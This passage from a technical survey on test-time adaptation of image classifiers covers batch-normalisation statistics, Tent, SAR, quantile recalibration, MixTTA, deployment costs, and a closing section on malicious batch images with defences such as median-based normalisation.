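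In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, adapting a network trained with AugMix reduced its average error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 10.8%. But error rose on 10 of the 15 corruptions, and most of the average improvement came from pixelation and Gaussian noise.

OfficeHome shows no gain in either study, although its images also differ in style. So a change of style doesn't ensure a gain, and it's hard to tell in advance whether style or another part of the shift causes the errors.

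The same 2021 paper includes a small comparison of a change of style and a change of collection, using networks that had seen unlabelled images of the new kind during training. With one training method (DANN), adaptation lowered the error from 11.4% to 6.2% on digits pasted over patches of photographs, but left it at 25.0% on STL10, another photograph collection. With a second training method, adaptation lowered the error on both, from 4.8% to 3.9% on the digits and from 28.7% to 24.6% on STL10.

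### A black border

Adaptation can also do harm when the classes are perfectly balanced and every image changes in the same way. Burns and Steinhardt showed this in 2021 by blacking out a quarter of the image's width on each side of every test image, leaving only the central 25% of the area.

| Dataset | Unadapted accuracy | Test-batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 22.6% | 11.8% |

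The unadapted networks had already lost a lot of accuracy because the border hides part of the object. Adaptation then removed almost half of the remaining accuracy on TinyImageNet.

This happens because a BN layer pools all positions in a channel. The border changes the activations near the edge, which moves the pooled mean and variance, so the layer also adjusts the centre, which needed no correction. Burns and Steinhardt saw this in the activations of both an early and a later layer. The border was darker than normal input in the channel they show from the early layer, and brighter in the one from the later layer. In both cases, matching the mean gave the centre the wrong scale.

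In one worked example, a channel has two positions. Activations at the first have a mean of 2 for one class and 6 for the other, while activations at the second have a mean of 4 for both. The standard deviation is 1 for each class at each position. The classes are equally common, and the classifier predicts the class from whether the first activation is above 4. It is wrong 2.3% of the time.

The first position has mean 4 and variance 5, of which 1 is the spread within each class and 4 comes from the distance between the classes. The second has mean 4 and variance 1. Pooling the two gives

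mean = 4, variance = (5 + 1)/2 = 3

Now a border sets the second activation to 0 in every image. The first position hasn't changed, so the classifier would still be wrong only 2.3% of the time. But the pooled statistics have changed:

mean = (4 + 0)/2 = 2, variance = (5 + 0)/2 + 2² = 6.5

The 2² arises because the means of the two positions, 4 and 0, each lie 2 away from the pooled mean. To restore the training mean and variance, normalisation replaces an activation x with

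x̃ = √(3/6.5) · (x − 2) + 4 ≈ 0.68 · (x − 2) + 4

| Class | Centre before | Centre after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 4.0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Upper | 6 | 6.7 | 2.3% | almost 0% |

The lower class lands exactly on the boundary, and the total error rises from 2.3% to 25%.

Burns and Steinhardt give the scale factor as √2, but it should be 0.68. They average the variances within each class and position and leave out the distances between the means, which a real BN layer would include. The correct factor squeezes the activations together instead of stretching them. Their conclusion still holds, because the lower class is centred on the new pooled mean, so it moves to 4 whatever the factor is.

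If the border in this example covers a share f of the positions, the pooled mean becomes 4(1 − f), and adaptation has the same effect as moving the decision boundary from 4 to that value. With a quarter of the positions covered, the boundary moves to 3 and the error on the lower class is 16%. With three-quarters covered, as in the experiment, it moves to 1 and the error rises to 84%. Real networks did better, presumably because a black border doesn't move every channel so far from its usual mean.

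Borders are fairly common in practice. Widescreen films have black bars, and some endoscopes produce a round picture inside a black square. Cropping out the borders before classification avoids the problem if the operator knows about them.

### A changed mix of sub-groups within a class

Many classes contain distinct groups. A camera trap's photographs of foxes, for instance, may include colour pictures taken by day and grey infrared ones taken at night. If the share of night pictures rises, the means and variances change, even though foxes are as common as before and each kind of picture looks the same as it did in training.

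Burns and Steinhardt work this out for one class, which the classifier recognises by a negative activation. In training, half its images centre on −9 and half on −1, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The class has mean −5 and variance 1 + 4² = 17. At test time, the first group makes up three-quarters of the class, so that

mean = ¾ · (−9) + ¼ · (−1) = −7

variance = 1 + ¾ · 2² + ¼ · 6² = 13

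Restoring the old mean and variance gives

x̃ = √(17/13) · (x + 7) − 5 ≈ 1.14 · (x + 7) − 5

The group at −9 moves to −7.3, which is harmless. The group at −1 moves to about +1.9, on the wrong side of zero.

| Situation | Error on the group at −1 | Error on the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| New mix, unadapted | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| New mix, adapted | 94.8% | 23.7% |

The new mix makes the task easier, since the group at −9 is far from the boundary. The error falls to half its training level without adaptation but rises to three times that level with adaptation, which also gives nearly all the images in the smaller group the wrong label.

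In this example the class has its own statistics, which is more favourable than what a plain BN layer does. Methods that keep a separate mean for each class, such as pFedBBN, protect against a change in the mix of classes but not against a change in the mix of sub-groups within a class. They would need separate statistics for each sub-group, which they can't compute directly because the sub-groups are unlabelled.

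Waterbirds, in the table above, may be an example of this on real pictures. The dataset combines birds with land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, and the test set removes that correlation, so the mix of backgrounds within each class changes. Adaptation raised the error by nine points. Zhao, Liu and colleagues did not trace the cause, so this explanation is only plausible.

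In ColoredMNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label in training, and the test set reverses this relation. The 85.6% error means the network had mostly learned to classify by colour. If colours and digits are each about as common as before and only their pairing has changed, each channel's mean and variance will hardly change. That would explain why adapting these statistics made so little difference.

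A batch can also contain images of unknown classes. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) varied the share of such images in the stream and compared three networks. Accuracy fluctuated most in a ResNet-50 with BN, less in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and least in a vision transformer with layer normalisation. This order would be expected if unknown images distort the statistics they share with known ones, although the transformer differs from the other networks in more than its normalisation.

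### Clean images and training crops

The slight loss on clean images, which comes from the padded crops used in training, is also a sub-group problem. Padded images were one group in the training set, but the test set has none. This doesn't hurt the unadapted network, but test-batch normalisation corrects for it as if it were a shift.

Burns and Steinhardt traced the effect in a single channel of the first BN layer. A padded image produced a spike of activations near 0.5, which mostly disappeared without the padding. This lowered the channel's mean, so normalisation raised all the other activations.

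Their fix, as described earlier, takes the statistics from randomly cropped test images. These are their accuracies from 2021:

| Test set | Unadapted | Statistics from plain images | Statistics from cropped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
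| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

The fix helps on six of the eight test sets but makes results worse on ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet. Both are ImageNet sets with altered textures, and the reason may be how the images are cropped, though Burns and Steinhardt did not test this. Cropping a CIFAR-10 image only moves it a few pixels, so noise or blur looks the same afterwards. Standard ImageNet training cuts out a random part of the photograph and resizes it, which makes the grain of the noise coarser or finer. Statistics from the resized crops would describe a somewhat different corruption from the one in the images to be classified.

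Calibration was also slightly worse with cropped images than with plain ones. Expected calibration error was 0.4 to 1.7 points higher on all three corruption benchmarks and on Stylized ImageNet, though still far below that of the unadapted network.

### The disagreement over ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 was collected in imitation of ImageNet, so its photographs should look much the same. Networks are less accurate on it, but the reason may have little to do with how the images look. Schneider and colleagues cite an analysis by Engstrom and colleagues (2020) that attributes all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop to statistical bias in how ImageNetV2's creators selected the images. If so, new batch-normalisation statistics have little to correct and will at best leave accuracy unchanged.

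Three groups have measured the loss and got different results. Schneider and colleagues (2020) found that the adapted network matched the unadapted one once batches were large enough. Nado and colleagues (2020) reported a loss of 3.7 points, and Burns and Steinhardt (2021) reported a loss of 2.3 points.

Batch size probably accounts for some of the largest loss. Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics for each batch, using 100 images per batch on ImageNet-C. They don't state the batch size for ImageNetV2, but a batch of 100 can contain at most a tenth of the 1,000 classes. Their network was trained on random crops, so the augmentation mismatch may also have contributed to the loss.

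Burns and Steinhardt had the whole test set available, so estimation error should matter less. Their unadapted network scored 63.2%, and adaptation lowered this to 60.9%. Using cropped images for the statistics raised the adapted result to 63.8%, so augmentation seems to explain the loss. (Their text gives 63.2% as the figure for ordinary adaptation, but their table shows that it belongs to the unadapted network.)

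Cropping doesn't explain everything, though. Schneider and colleagues used the same public ResNet-50, with the same training crops, and saw no such loss with large batches. Cropping also gained 2.9 points on ImageNetV2 but only 0.4 on the ordinary ImageNet images, which is odd if the two sets look alike. The groups may have gathered their statistics differently, for example one with a running average and the other with a single large batch.

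None of the three found that plain test-batch normalisation improved accuracy on ImageNetV2. In 2023, Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by over six points on CIFAR-10.1, a similar re-collection of CIFAR-10. In 2026, none of the methods that *Tempora* tested on a ResNet-50 exceeded the unadapted model's 63.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2, including methods far more elaborate than replacing the statistics.

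## Which models gain, and what entropy minimisation adds

Test-batch normalisation works only on networks with BN layers, because other kinds of normalisation store no means and variances from training. Anyone choosing a network therefore has to compare an adapted BN network with unadapted networks of other kinds. Those who already have a BN network can also retrain part of it on the incoming images.

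### Networks that ignore the batch

The common alternatives to BN differ in which activations share a mean and variance. In a convolutional network they work as follows:

| Layer | Activations that share a mean and variance |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation (BN) | One channel, all images in the batch |
| Instance normalisation | One channel, one image |
| Group normalisation (GN) | Several channels, one image |
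| Layer normalisation (LN) | All channels, one image |

Vision transformers split an image into patches and usually apply LN to each patch separately. Fixup initialisation sets the starting weights so that a deep network can train without normalisation layers.

Instance normalisation removes the overall level of every channel, as BN does with a batch of one image. GN and LN keep the differences between channels that share a mean, so a network can still distinguish an image with a lot of fur and few wheels from one with little fur and many wheels. In 2020, Nado and colleagues trained the same network with different normalisation layers and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Instance normalisation improved calibration but reduced accuracy, while BN with test-batch statistics improved both.

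The same year, Schneider and colleagues trained GN and Fixup versions of three ResNets and compared them with the BN versions on ImageNet-C. The table gives mCE, so lower is better.

| Network | BN, unadapted | BN, adapted | GN | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 59.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 67.6 |

The unadapted BN networks did worst at every depth and the adapted ones did best. The Fixup and BN ResNet-50s had almost equal error on ordinary ImageNet images (24.2% and 23.9%), so clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference between them.

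The order changes when the images in a batch have no shift in common. These are error rates for ResNet-50:

| Test set | BN, unadapted | BN, adapted | GN | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 78.2% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions shuffled | 61.1% | 60.9% | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8% | 59.9% | 61.2% | 65.0% |

GN and Fixup beat adapted BN by about five points on ObjectNet and four on the shuffled corruptions. Adapted BN leads on ImageNet-R, but by only 1.3 points over GN.

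More recent GN networks have also caught up on ordinary ImageNet-C. In 2025 tests by Mehrbod and colleagues, an unadapted GN ResNet-50 scored 32.6% at severity 5, and an adapted BN ResNet-50 scored 32.5%. At severity 3, the GN network led by 55.7% to 52.7%. A well-trained network can therefore match an adapted BN network without using a batch. The comparison doesn't establish that GN is the better layer, though, because the networks came from public model libraries and probably had different training recipes. Without adaptation, the GN network led by almost nine points even at severity 1, where there is little shift to remove.

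### Pre-training on billions of images

In 2020, Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation did not help ResNeXt-101 networks trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet.

| Network | Pre-training | mCE, unadapted | mCE, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | None | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | Instagram | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Instagram | 45.7 | 47.3 |

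The first two rows have the same architecture, so the gain is lost because of pre-training, not network size. Nado and colleagues found the same year that test-batch normalisation also hurt an EfficientNet trained with Noisy Student, which used 300 million extra images.

Their explanation is that the extra images probably included many that resemble the corruptions, and that the training statistics contain this information. The first claim is plausible, but the second is hard to accept because a channel has only one stored mean and one stored variance, which can't fit noise, blur and fog at once if each moves the channel differently. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh found that statistics from one corruption often made results worse on another.

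Schneider and colleagues suggest instead that pre-training removes the shift in means and variances. If the network has learned to respond similarly to clean and corrupted images, the training statistics still fit, and re-estimating them on test data adds only estimation error. Measuring how far each corruption shifts a pre-trained network's statistics would test this directly.

A model that already scores well on a robustness benchmark can still gain from adaptation. The ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an mCE of 44.5 before adaptation, slightly better than the largest Instagram network's, and adaptation lowered it to 38.0.

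### How common BN still is

Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2020 that almost all leading image classifiers contained BN, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Mehrbod and colleagues describe GN and LN as increasingly common, and *MixTTA* (Jung, Kim and Lee, 2026) presents its main results on a vision transformer with LN and its ResNet results in a supplement.

Researchers also still test networks with BN. *Tempora* used a ResNet-50 in 2026, and the EfficientViT that Jiang and colleagues tested is a vision transformer with BN layers. But the networks researchers test may differ from those companies run, so the share of deployed classifiers with BN remains uncertain.

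### Tent: learning from unlabelled predictions

Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) combines test-batch statistics with training on the test images. It trains only the affine parameters γ and β, which make up about 53,000 of the 25.6 million parameters in a ResNet-50, or 0.2%.

For each batch, Tent normalises with the test-batch statistics and computes the class probabilities p(c) for every image. It then measures how undecided the network is by the entropy

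E = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. A gradient step changes γ and β so as to lower the average entropy, and the new values carry over to the next batch.

A network with two classes and a single score s shows what such a step does. The first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the slope of the entropy is

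dE/ds = −s · p(1 − p)

A small step therefore makes a positive score more positive and a negative one more negative, whether or not the prediction is right. This helps if most predictions are already right, because the network learns mainly from correct answers. Test-batch normalisation makes correct predictions more likely by correcting the statistics first.

The slope also shows how an uneven batch can push the network towards predicting a single class. Suppose s = γx + β, with γ = 1 and β = 0, and 60 images have a score of +1 while 40 have −1. The slopes for β mostly cancel, but their average is −0.2 × 0.197, or about −0.04, so the step raises β. This moves the boundary towards the smaller group. Any images of that group near the boundary switch sides, which makes the next batch look even more uneven. Eventually the network can assign every image to the same class with full confidence,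 at which point the entropy is zero.

### What the statistics and the gradient steps each contribute

Two sets of tests compare test-batch normalisation with Tent. Mehrbod and colleagues reset Tent's parameters after every batch, so it could take only one step before predicting. In the 2023 tests of DELTA, Tent kept its updates between batches. The table gives accuracy for networks with BN.

| Benchmark | Tent's updates | Unadapted | Test-batch normalisation | Tent |
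|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Reset each batch | 46.8% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Reset each batch | 31.1% | 56.4% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet-C | Reset each batch | 19.4% | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Kept | about 53% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet-C | Kept | about 18% | about 31.5% | 42.0% |

A single step adds practically nothing, so in the first three rows the whole gain comes from the statistics. When the updates accumulate, entropy minimisation adds 3.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and about 10 on ImageNet-C. The statistics still provide more than half of the total gain on both. (The DELTA tests used moderately imbalanced classes in random order and averaged accuracy over classes.)

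Networks without BN have no batch statistics to replace, so any change in accuracy under Tent comes from its gradient steps. In 2026, Jung and colleagues ran Tent on a vision transformer with LN at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, and average accuracy rose from 31.6% to 51.2%. Entropy minimisation can thus produce a large gain by itself, but it lowers accuracy on some corruptions. On frosted images, accuracy fell from 26.6% to 21.2%.

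### Does BN make the training unstable?

*Adapt in the Wild* argues that it does, because Tent learns from predictions that depend on the BN statistics, which small, mixed or one-sided batches distort. The paper, which describes the 2023 SAR method and its 2025 extension SAR², compares a BN ResNet-50, a GN ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with LN.

The paper creates an uneven stream by dividing the test into 1,000 steps, one for each ImageNet class, and drawing 100 images at each step. At each step, one class is more likely than the others by a chosen ratio. The classes are balanced at a ratio of 1 and arrive one after another at an infinite ratio. The accuracy of Tent on the BN network fell steeply as the ratio rose, and it also fell severely with batches smaller than eight. The GN network and the transformer were less sensitive to both the ratio and the batch size.

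The table gives average accuracy at severity 5 of ImageNet-C. "Mixed" means that 15 corruptions arrive together.

| Network and stream | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN, sorted by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | – | – |
| BN, one image at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| GN, sorted by class | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| GN, one image at a time | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% | 53.8% |
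| GN, mixed | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| LN, sorted by class | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| LN, one image at a time | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| LN, mixed | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 61.2% |

The BN network clearly fails, but training may have little to do with it. Test-batch normalisation without any gradient steps scored 3.1% on class-sorted ImageNet-C in tests by Gong and colleagues, and 0.1% on single images in tests by Lim and colleagues. Tent's 2.1% and 0.1% are about what the wrong statistics would produce by themselves. The results are good evidence against using batch statistics on such streams, but weaker evidence that BN destabilises training itself.

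GN and LN do not make entropy minimisation safe either. Tent reduced the GN network's accuracy in all three streams. With balanced classes at severity 5, it still harmed the GN network but worked well on the BN network. Good batch statistics apparently give Tent better predictions to learn from, an advantage that a GN network lacks.

### How SAR prevents collapse

*Adapt in the Wild* followed a GN network as it collapsed under severe Gaussian noise. The gradients first grew sharply and then shrank almost to zero, while the predictions converged on one class. At severity 3, the gradients stayed stable and the network did not collapse.

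SAR is therefore designed to keep large, noisy gradients out of the training. Gradient scale differs between networks and corruptions, so no single limit on gradient size would suit them all, and SAR filters images by entropy instead. With 1,000 classes, entropy can't exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and SAR uses only images whose entropy is below 40% of that, about 2.8. In one test on 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise, 12,710 contributed to the updates.

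Some images pass this filter and still have large gradients. For these, SAR looks for parameters at which a small disturbance hardly changes the entropy. Writing θ for the affine parameters and g for the gradient of the entropy, it first moves them a distance ρ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest:

θ′ = θ + ρ · g/‖g‖

It then computes the gradient at θ′ and uses it to update θ. If the entropy has a narrow dip at θ, the gradient at θ′ is steep and the update moves the parameters out of the dip. As a last resort, SAR restores the parameters from before adaptation when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

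The 2025 extension, SAR², also looks inside the network. It treats an image's final features as a list of D numbers and tracks two quantities. Redundancy adds up the squared correlations between different features, with rᵢⱼ for the correlation of features i and j:

R = Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (D − 1)

Inequity measures whether the average feature list favours some class. With K classes, and p̄ for the probabilities that the classifier gives to the average list,

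I = ln K + Σ p̄(c) · ln p̄(c)

For two classes, the inequity I is zero if the average prediction gives each class 50%, and 0.37 if it gives one 90% and the other 10%. During the collapse, inequity grew faster and faster from early on, and redundancy rose sharply as accuracy fell.

SAR² adds both quantities to the loss to keep them low. It computes them from a running average of the features of each predicted class rather than from the batch average, because the average prediction for a batch of trucks should favour trucks and shouldn't be penalised for it. Classes missing from the batch also still count this way.

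SAR² improves on SAR most on long, difficult streams. When the GN network faced one corruption after another without resets, on images sorted by class, its average accuracy was 30.6% without adaptation, 27.4% with SAR and 49.3% with SAR².

### What means and variances leave out

Tent and SAR still give each channel its own scale and offset, as test-batch normalisation does, and this correction can't change the shape of the channel's distribution. For example, a channel whose activations are −1 or +1 equally often has mean 0 and variance 1. So does a channel whose activations are 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or +2 equally often. Normalisation applies the same correction to both, although the next layer may respond to them very differently.

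It can't undo mixing between channels either. Suppose one channel responds to edges (u) and another to grain (v), both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two are uncorrelated in training. A noisy camera makes the edge channel respond partly to grain, so it becomes u + 0.5v. BN divides by the new standard deviation, 1.12, but the channel still has a correlation of 0.45 with the grain channel. Recovering u would require subtracting 0.5v.

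Nado and colleagues saw signs of such a remainder in 2020. They measured how a ResNet-20's final features vary together, using covariance matrices, and compared the matrices for clean and corrupted images. Test-batch normalisation brought the matrices closer but left a visible difference. They suggest this difference is one reason the network stayed less confident on corrupted images than on clean ones.

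### Adaptive Quantile Recalibration

Mehrbod and colleagues address the shape of the distribution with Adaptive Quantile Recalibration (AQR), the percentile method described earlier. Before deployment, it passes 10,000 training images through the network and records percentiles 0 to 100 of each channel, just after the normalisation layer. At test time it computes the same percentiles from the batch. If an activation x lies between the test percentiles tⱼ and tⱼ₊₁, and the corresponding training percentiles are sⱼ and sⱼ₊₁, its new value is

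x̃ = sⱼ + (x − tⱼ)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ) · (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ)

If the 70th and 71st percentiles are 1.0 and 1.2 in the test batch and 0.6 and 0.7 in training, an activation of 1.1, which is halfway between the two test percentiles, becomes 0.65, which is halfway between the two training percentiles.

The largest value among 10,000 images is usually more extreme than the largest in a batch of 128, so matching the two would stretch the top of the distribution too far. For both ends of the distribution, AQR instead draws 100 training values at a time, records their minimum and maximum, and averages these over 1,000 draws. This raised a BN ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 30.8% to 33.7% with batches of 128. Cutting off everything beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles reduced accuracy to 3.4%.

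AQR works on the output of a normalisation layer, so the type of layer doesn't matter. The table gives accuracy at severity 5 with batches of 128, first unadapted and then with AQR.

| Network | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, BN | 46.8% → 70.6% | 31.1% → 55.7% | 19.4% → 33.7% |
| ResNet, GN | 68.2% → 73.2% | 39.5% → 54.8% | 32.6% → 36.2% |
| Transformer, LN, pre-trained | 74.0% → 78.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% | 40.6% → 45.6% |
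| Transformer, LN, not pre-trained | 58.7% → 67.3% | 31.1% → 37.6% | 24.6% → 29.0% |

AQR improved every network in this table. The gains with GN and LN support Schneider and colleagues' 2020 suggestion that networks without BN also undergo an internal shift but have no stored statistics that reveal it. On the BN networks, most of the gain comes from the mean and variance. Test-batch normalisation scored 70.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 56.4% on CIFAR-100-C, where it beat AQR.

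AQR can also lower accuracy. With the GN network on ImageNet-C, it reduced accuracy at severity 1 from 70.6% to 69.0%. At severity 3 it raised accuracy on frosted-glass blur from 21.2% to 36.9%, but lowered it on speckle noise from 57.7% to 50.1%. The transformers did better on ImageNet-C when AQR was applied to only the upper half of the network. Mehrbod and colleagues suspect that uncorrected activations get past the earlier normalisation layers through the connections that bypass them.

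AQR has a drawback for GN and LN networks because it takes its percentiles from the whole batch, which makes their predictions depend on which images arrive together. If a batch contained only trucks, AQR would stretch the truck activations over the range that all the classes covered in training.

### MixTTA: correcting across channels

MixTTA adds a correction between channels to methods such as Tent and SAR. If x is the list of normalised channel values at one position, the layer's output becomes

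y = γ ⊙ x + (AB)ᵀx + β

where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The middle term adds a share of each channel to the others, so it could subtract the 0.5v in the example above.

A full table of these shares for 768 channels would have 589,824 entries per layer, and training one lowered accuracy to 0.1%. MixTTA instead builds the table from two narrow matrices, A with four columns and B with four rows, which have 6,144 entries in total. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves as before.

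Two further steps keep training stable. The first removes any contribution a channel makes to itself, since γ already handles that. The second removes 90% of the gradient along the direction in which the four-dimensional signal varies most, because the updates otherwise reinforce that direction until it dominates the others. In a test on snow-corrupted images ordered by class, accuracy collapsed without the second step.

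Jung and colleagues tested MixTTA on the vision transformer at severity 5 of ImageNet-C. DeYO and ReCAP are newer methods related to Tent that select more carefully which images to learn from.

| Method | One corruption at a time | With MixTTA | 15 corruptions mixed | With MixTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 51.2% | 55.2% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| SAR | 56.7% | 57.2% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| DeYO | 63.8% | 65.6% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
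| ReCAP | 64.0% | 64.9% | 60.1% | 62.4% |

MixTTA's gains are consistent but mostly small, and Tent with MixTTA still did worse on mixed corruptions than the unadapted network, which scored 31.6%. Tent's four-point gain on single corruptions comes mainly from snow and frost. Accuracy on snow rose from 18.1% to 57.2%, while accuracy on shot noise fell from 42.8% to 38.7%. MixTTA therefore seems to help Tent largely by preventing collapse on a few corruptions.

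It is less certain that MixTTA works by repairing the relations between channels. Jung and colleagues measured the distance between the covariance matrices of clean and corrupted images after each LN layer. The distance grew with corruption severity and was largest in early layers, where MixTTA also made its largest changes. But covariance matrices also contain the variances of single channels, so part of the distance may come from changes in variance rather than correlation. Making the largest changes in the same layers also doesn't show that MixTTA brings the correlations back towards their training values. It learns its corrections by entropy minimisation, with no record of those values to use as a target.

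## Running it in deployment: cost, hostile inputs and checks without labels

Normalising with test-batch statistics makes an image's predicted label depend on the other images in its batch, so an operator has to run, protect and check the system differently.

### One image, two labels

In the two-class example, with centres at −2 and +2 and standard deviations of 1, test-batch normalisation labels an image with activation 0.5 positive if the other images in the batch average less than 0.5, and negative if they average more. In random batches of 32 with equally common classes, the average of the other 31 images has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.40, so the image gets the negative label in about 11% of batches. Larger batches narrow the range of activations whose label depends on the rest of the batch, but don't eliminate it. In batches of 500, the image at 0.5 almost never gets the negative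 label, but an image at 0.1 still does in about 16% of them.

A doctor who submits the same scan twice may get two different predictions if the other images in the batch differ. To reproduce a disputed prediction, the operator must have kept either the whole batch or its statistics. For a ResNet-50, the statistics are about 53,000 numbers per batch, or 0.2 megabytes at four bytes each. Some serving software also fills incomplete batches with blank images, which would be included in the means and variances. Freezing the statistics of an early batch avoids these problems while conditions stay the same.

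### Delay and computing time

If images arrive at r per second, the first image in a batch of n waits (n − 1)/r seconds for the last one, and the average wait is half that. At 1,000 images per second, a batch of 32 fills in 31 milliseconds. At ten per second, the first image waits 3.1 seconds. A running average therefore suits a slow stream better, since it can update after every image.

The computation itself adds less. In 2024, Vianna and colleagues timed several methods on batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images, averaging over 50 runs.

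| Method | Seconds per batch | Multiple of the unadapted time |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Test-batch normalisation | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| Hybrid-TTN, first pass only | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| LAME | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| Hybrid-TTN | 0.89 | 3.9 |
| DELTA | 0.92 | 4.0 |
| Tent | 3.65 | 15.9 |

Test-batch normalisation added 0.16 seconds per batch, or about a third of a millisecond per image. Hybrid-TTN took more than twice as long because it runs the network twice. Tent's time was high partly because it ran ten rounds of adaptation per batch in this test instead of the usual one.

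The comparison may slightly understate the extra computation that test-batch normalisation needs. When the statistics are fixed, deployment software often merges a BN layer into the weights of the preceding convolution, so the layer adds no computation. This is not possible when the statistics change with every batch.

### Streams that don't wait

Most benchmarks wait for a method to finish one batch before supplying the next. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, Alfarra and colleagues (2023) instead supplied batches at a constant rate, one in the time the unadapted model needs to classify a batch. A method that takes three times as long adapts to only every third batch, and a second copy of the network classifies the batches in between without adapting further.

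They also tested a harsher version, for operators who can run only one model, in which random guesses replace the method's predictions while it is busy. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, with batches of 64. SHOT retrains the layers that extract features, EATA learns only from selected images, and DDA uses an image generator to clean up each image before classifying it.

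| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed, two models | Constant speed, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Test-batch normalisation | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Blend with training statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% | 85.3% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% | 87.0% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% | 89.7% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% | 92.6% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% | – |

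With two models, most of the methods that retrain the network still beat plain statistics, but by less. DDA loses its whole gain because it is busy for nearly the entire stream. With one model, every slow method does worse than not adapting. Random guessing is a pessimistic assumption, since a real system could repeat its last answer or drop the image.

Alfarra and colleagues write that the blend beats SAR on the constant-speed stream, but in their own results the blend has the higher error on ImageNet-C (66.7% against 63.4%). It has the lower error on ImageNet-3DCC (70.5% against 71.4%), a related dataset whose corruptions account for scene depth.

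The ranking also depends on how fast images arrive. On a slower stream, SAR rose to second place among five methods, behind EATA, which was best at every speed tested.

One group treats the extra time needed to compute new statistics as negligible, so test-batch normalisation never misses a batch in its tests. But Vianna and colleagues found that the method takes 1.7 times as long as the unadapted model, which would be too slow to keep up with the stream in those tests. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, so an operator would have to time the method on the hardware they plan to use.

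### Malicious images in the batch

Because a prediction can depend on the other images in the batch, an attacker can add images designed to change it. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that a few such images can cause a network to misclassify other people's unaltered images in the same batch.

Their main experiments assume a well-informed attacker, such as a malicious insider, who

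- knows the network's parameters,
- can read, but not change, the other images in the batch, and
- can add a limited number of images.

The attacker doesn't need the training data and, for the main attack, doesn't need to know which adaptation method is running. When the attacker controlled 5% of a batch of 200 ImageNet-C images, the model gave the targeted image the attacker's chosen wrong label in over 92% of trials. Wu and colleagues also report successful attacks when the added images had to look harmless, and when the attacker could not see the rest of the batch.

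A few extreme values can shift a batch's mean and inflate its standard deviation. Suppose 190 images have activations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten others each have an activation of 20. The batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. An ordinary image with a strong response of 2 then gets a normalised value of about 0.2, instead of the 2 it would get without the ten outliers.

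Wu and colleagues found that it worked to combine a base network trained to resist manipulated images with a method that makes the statistics harder to distort, such as blending in the training statistics, which the attacker cannot change. In the example, a blending weight of α = 0.1 reduces the shift of the mean from 1 to 0.1. The later BN layers need the most protection because the attack changed their statistics most. An operator could also keep images from different customers in separate batches, so that attackers could harm only their own results.

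Another defence, *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), replaces the mean with the median. In the example, the ten extreme images move the median by only 0.07, and making them more extreme would not move it further.

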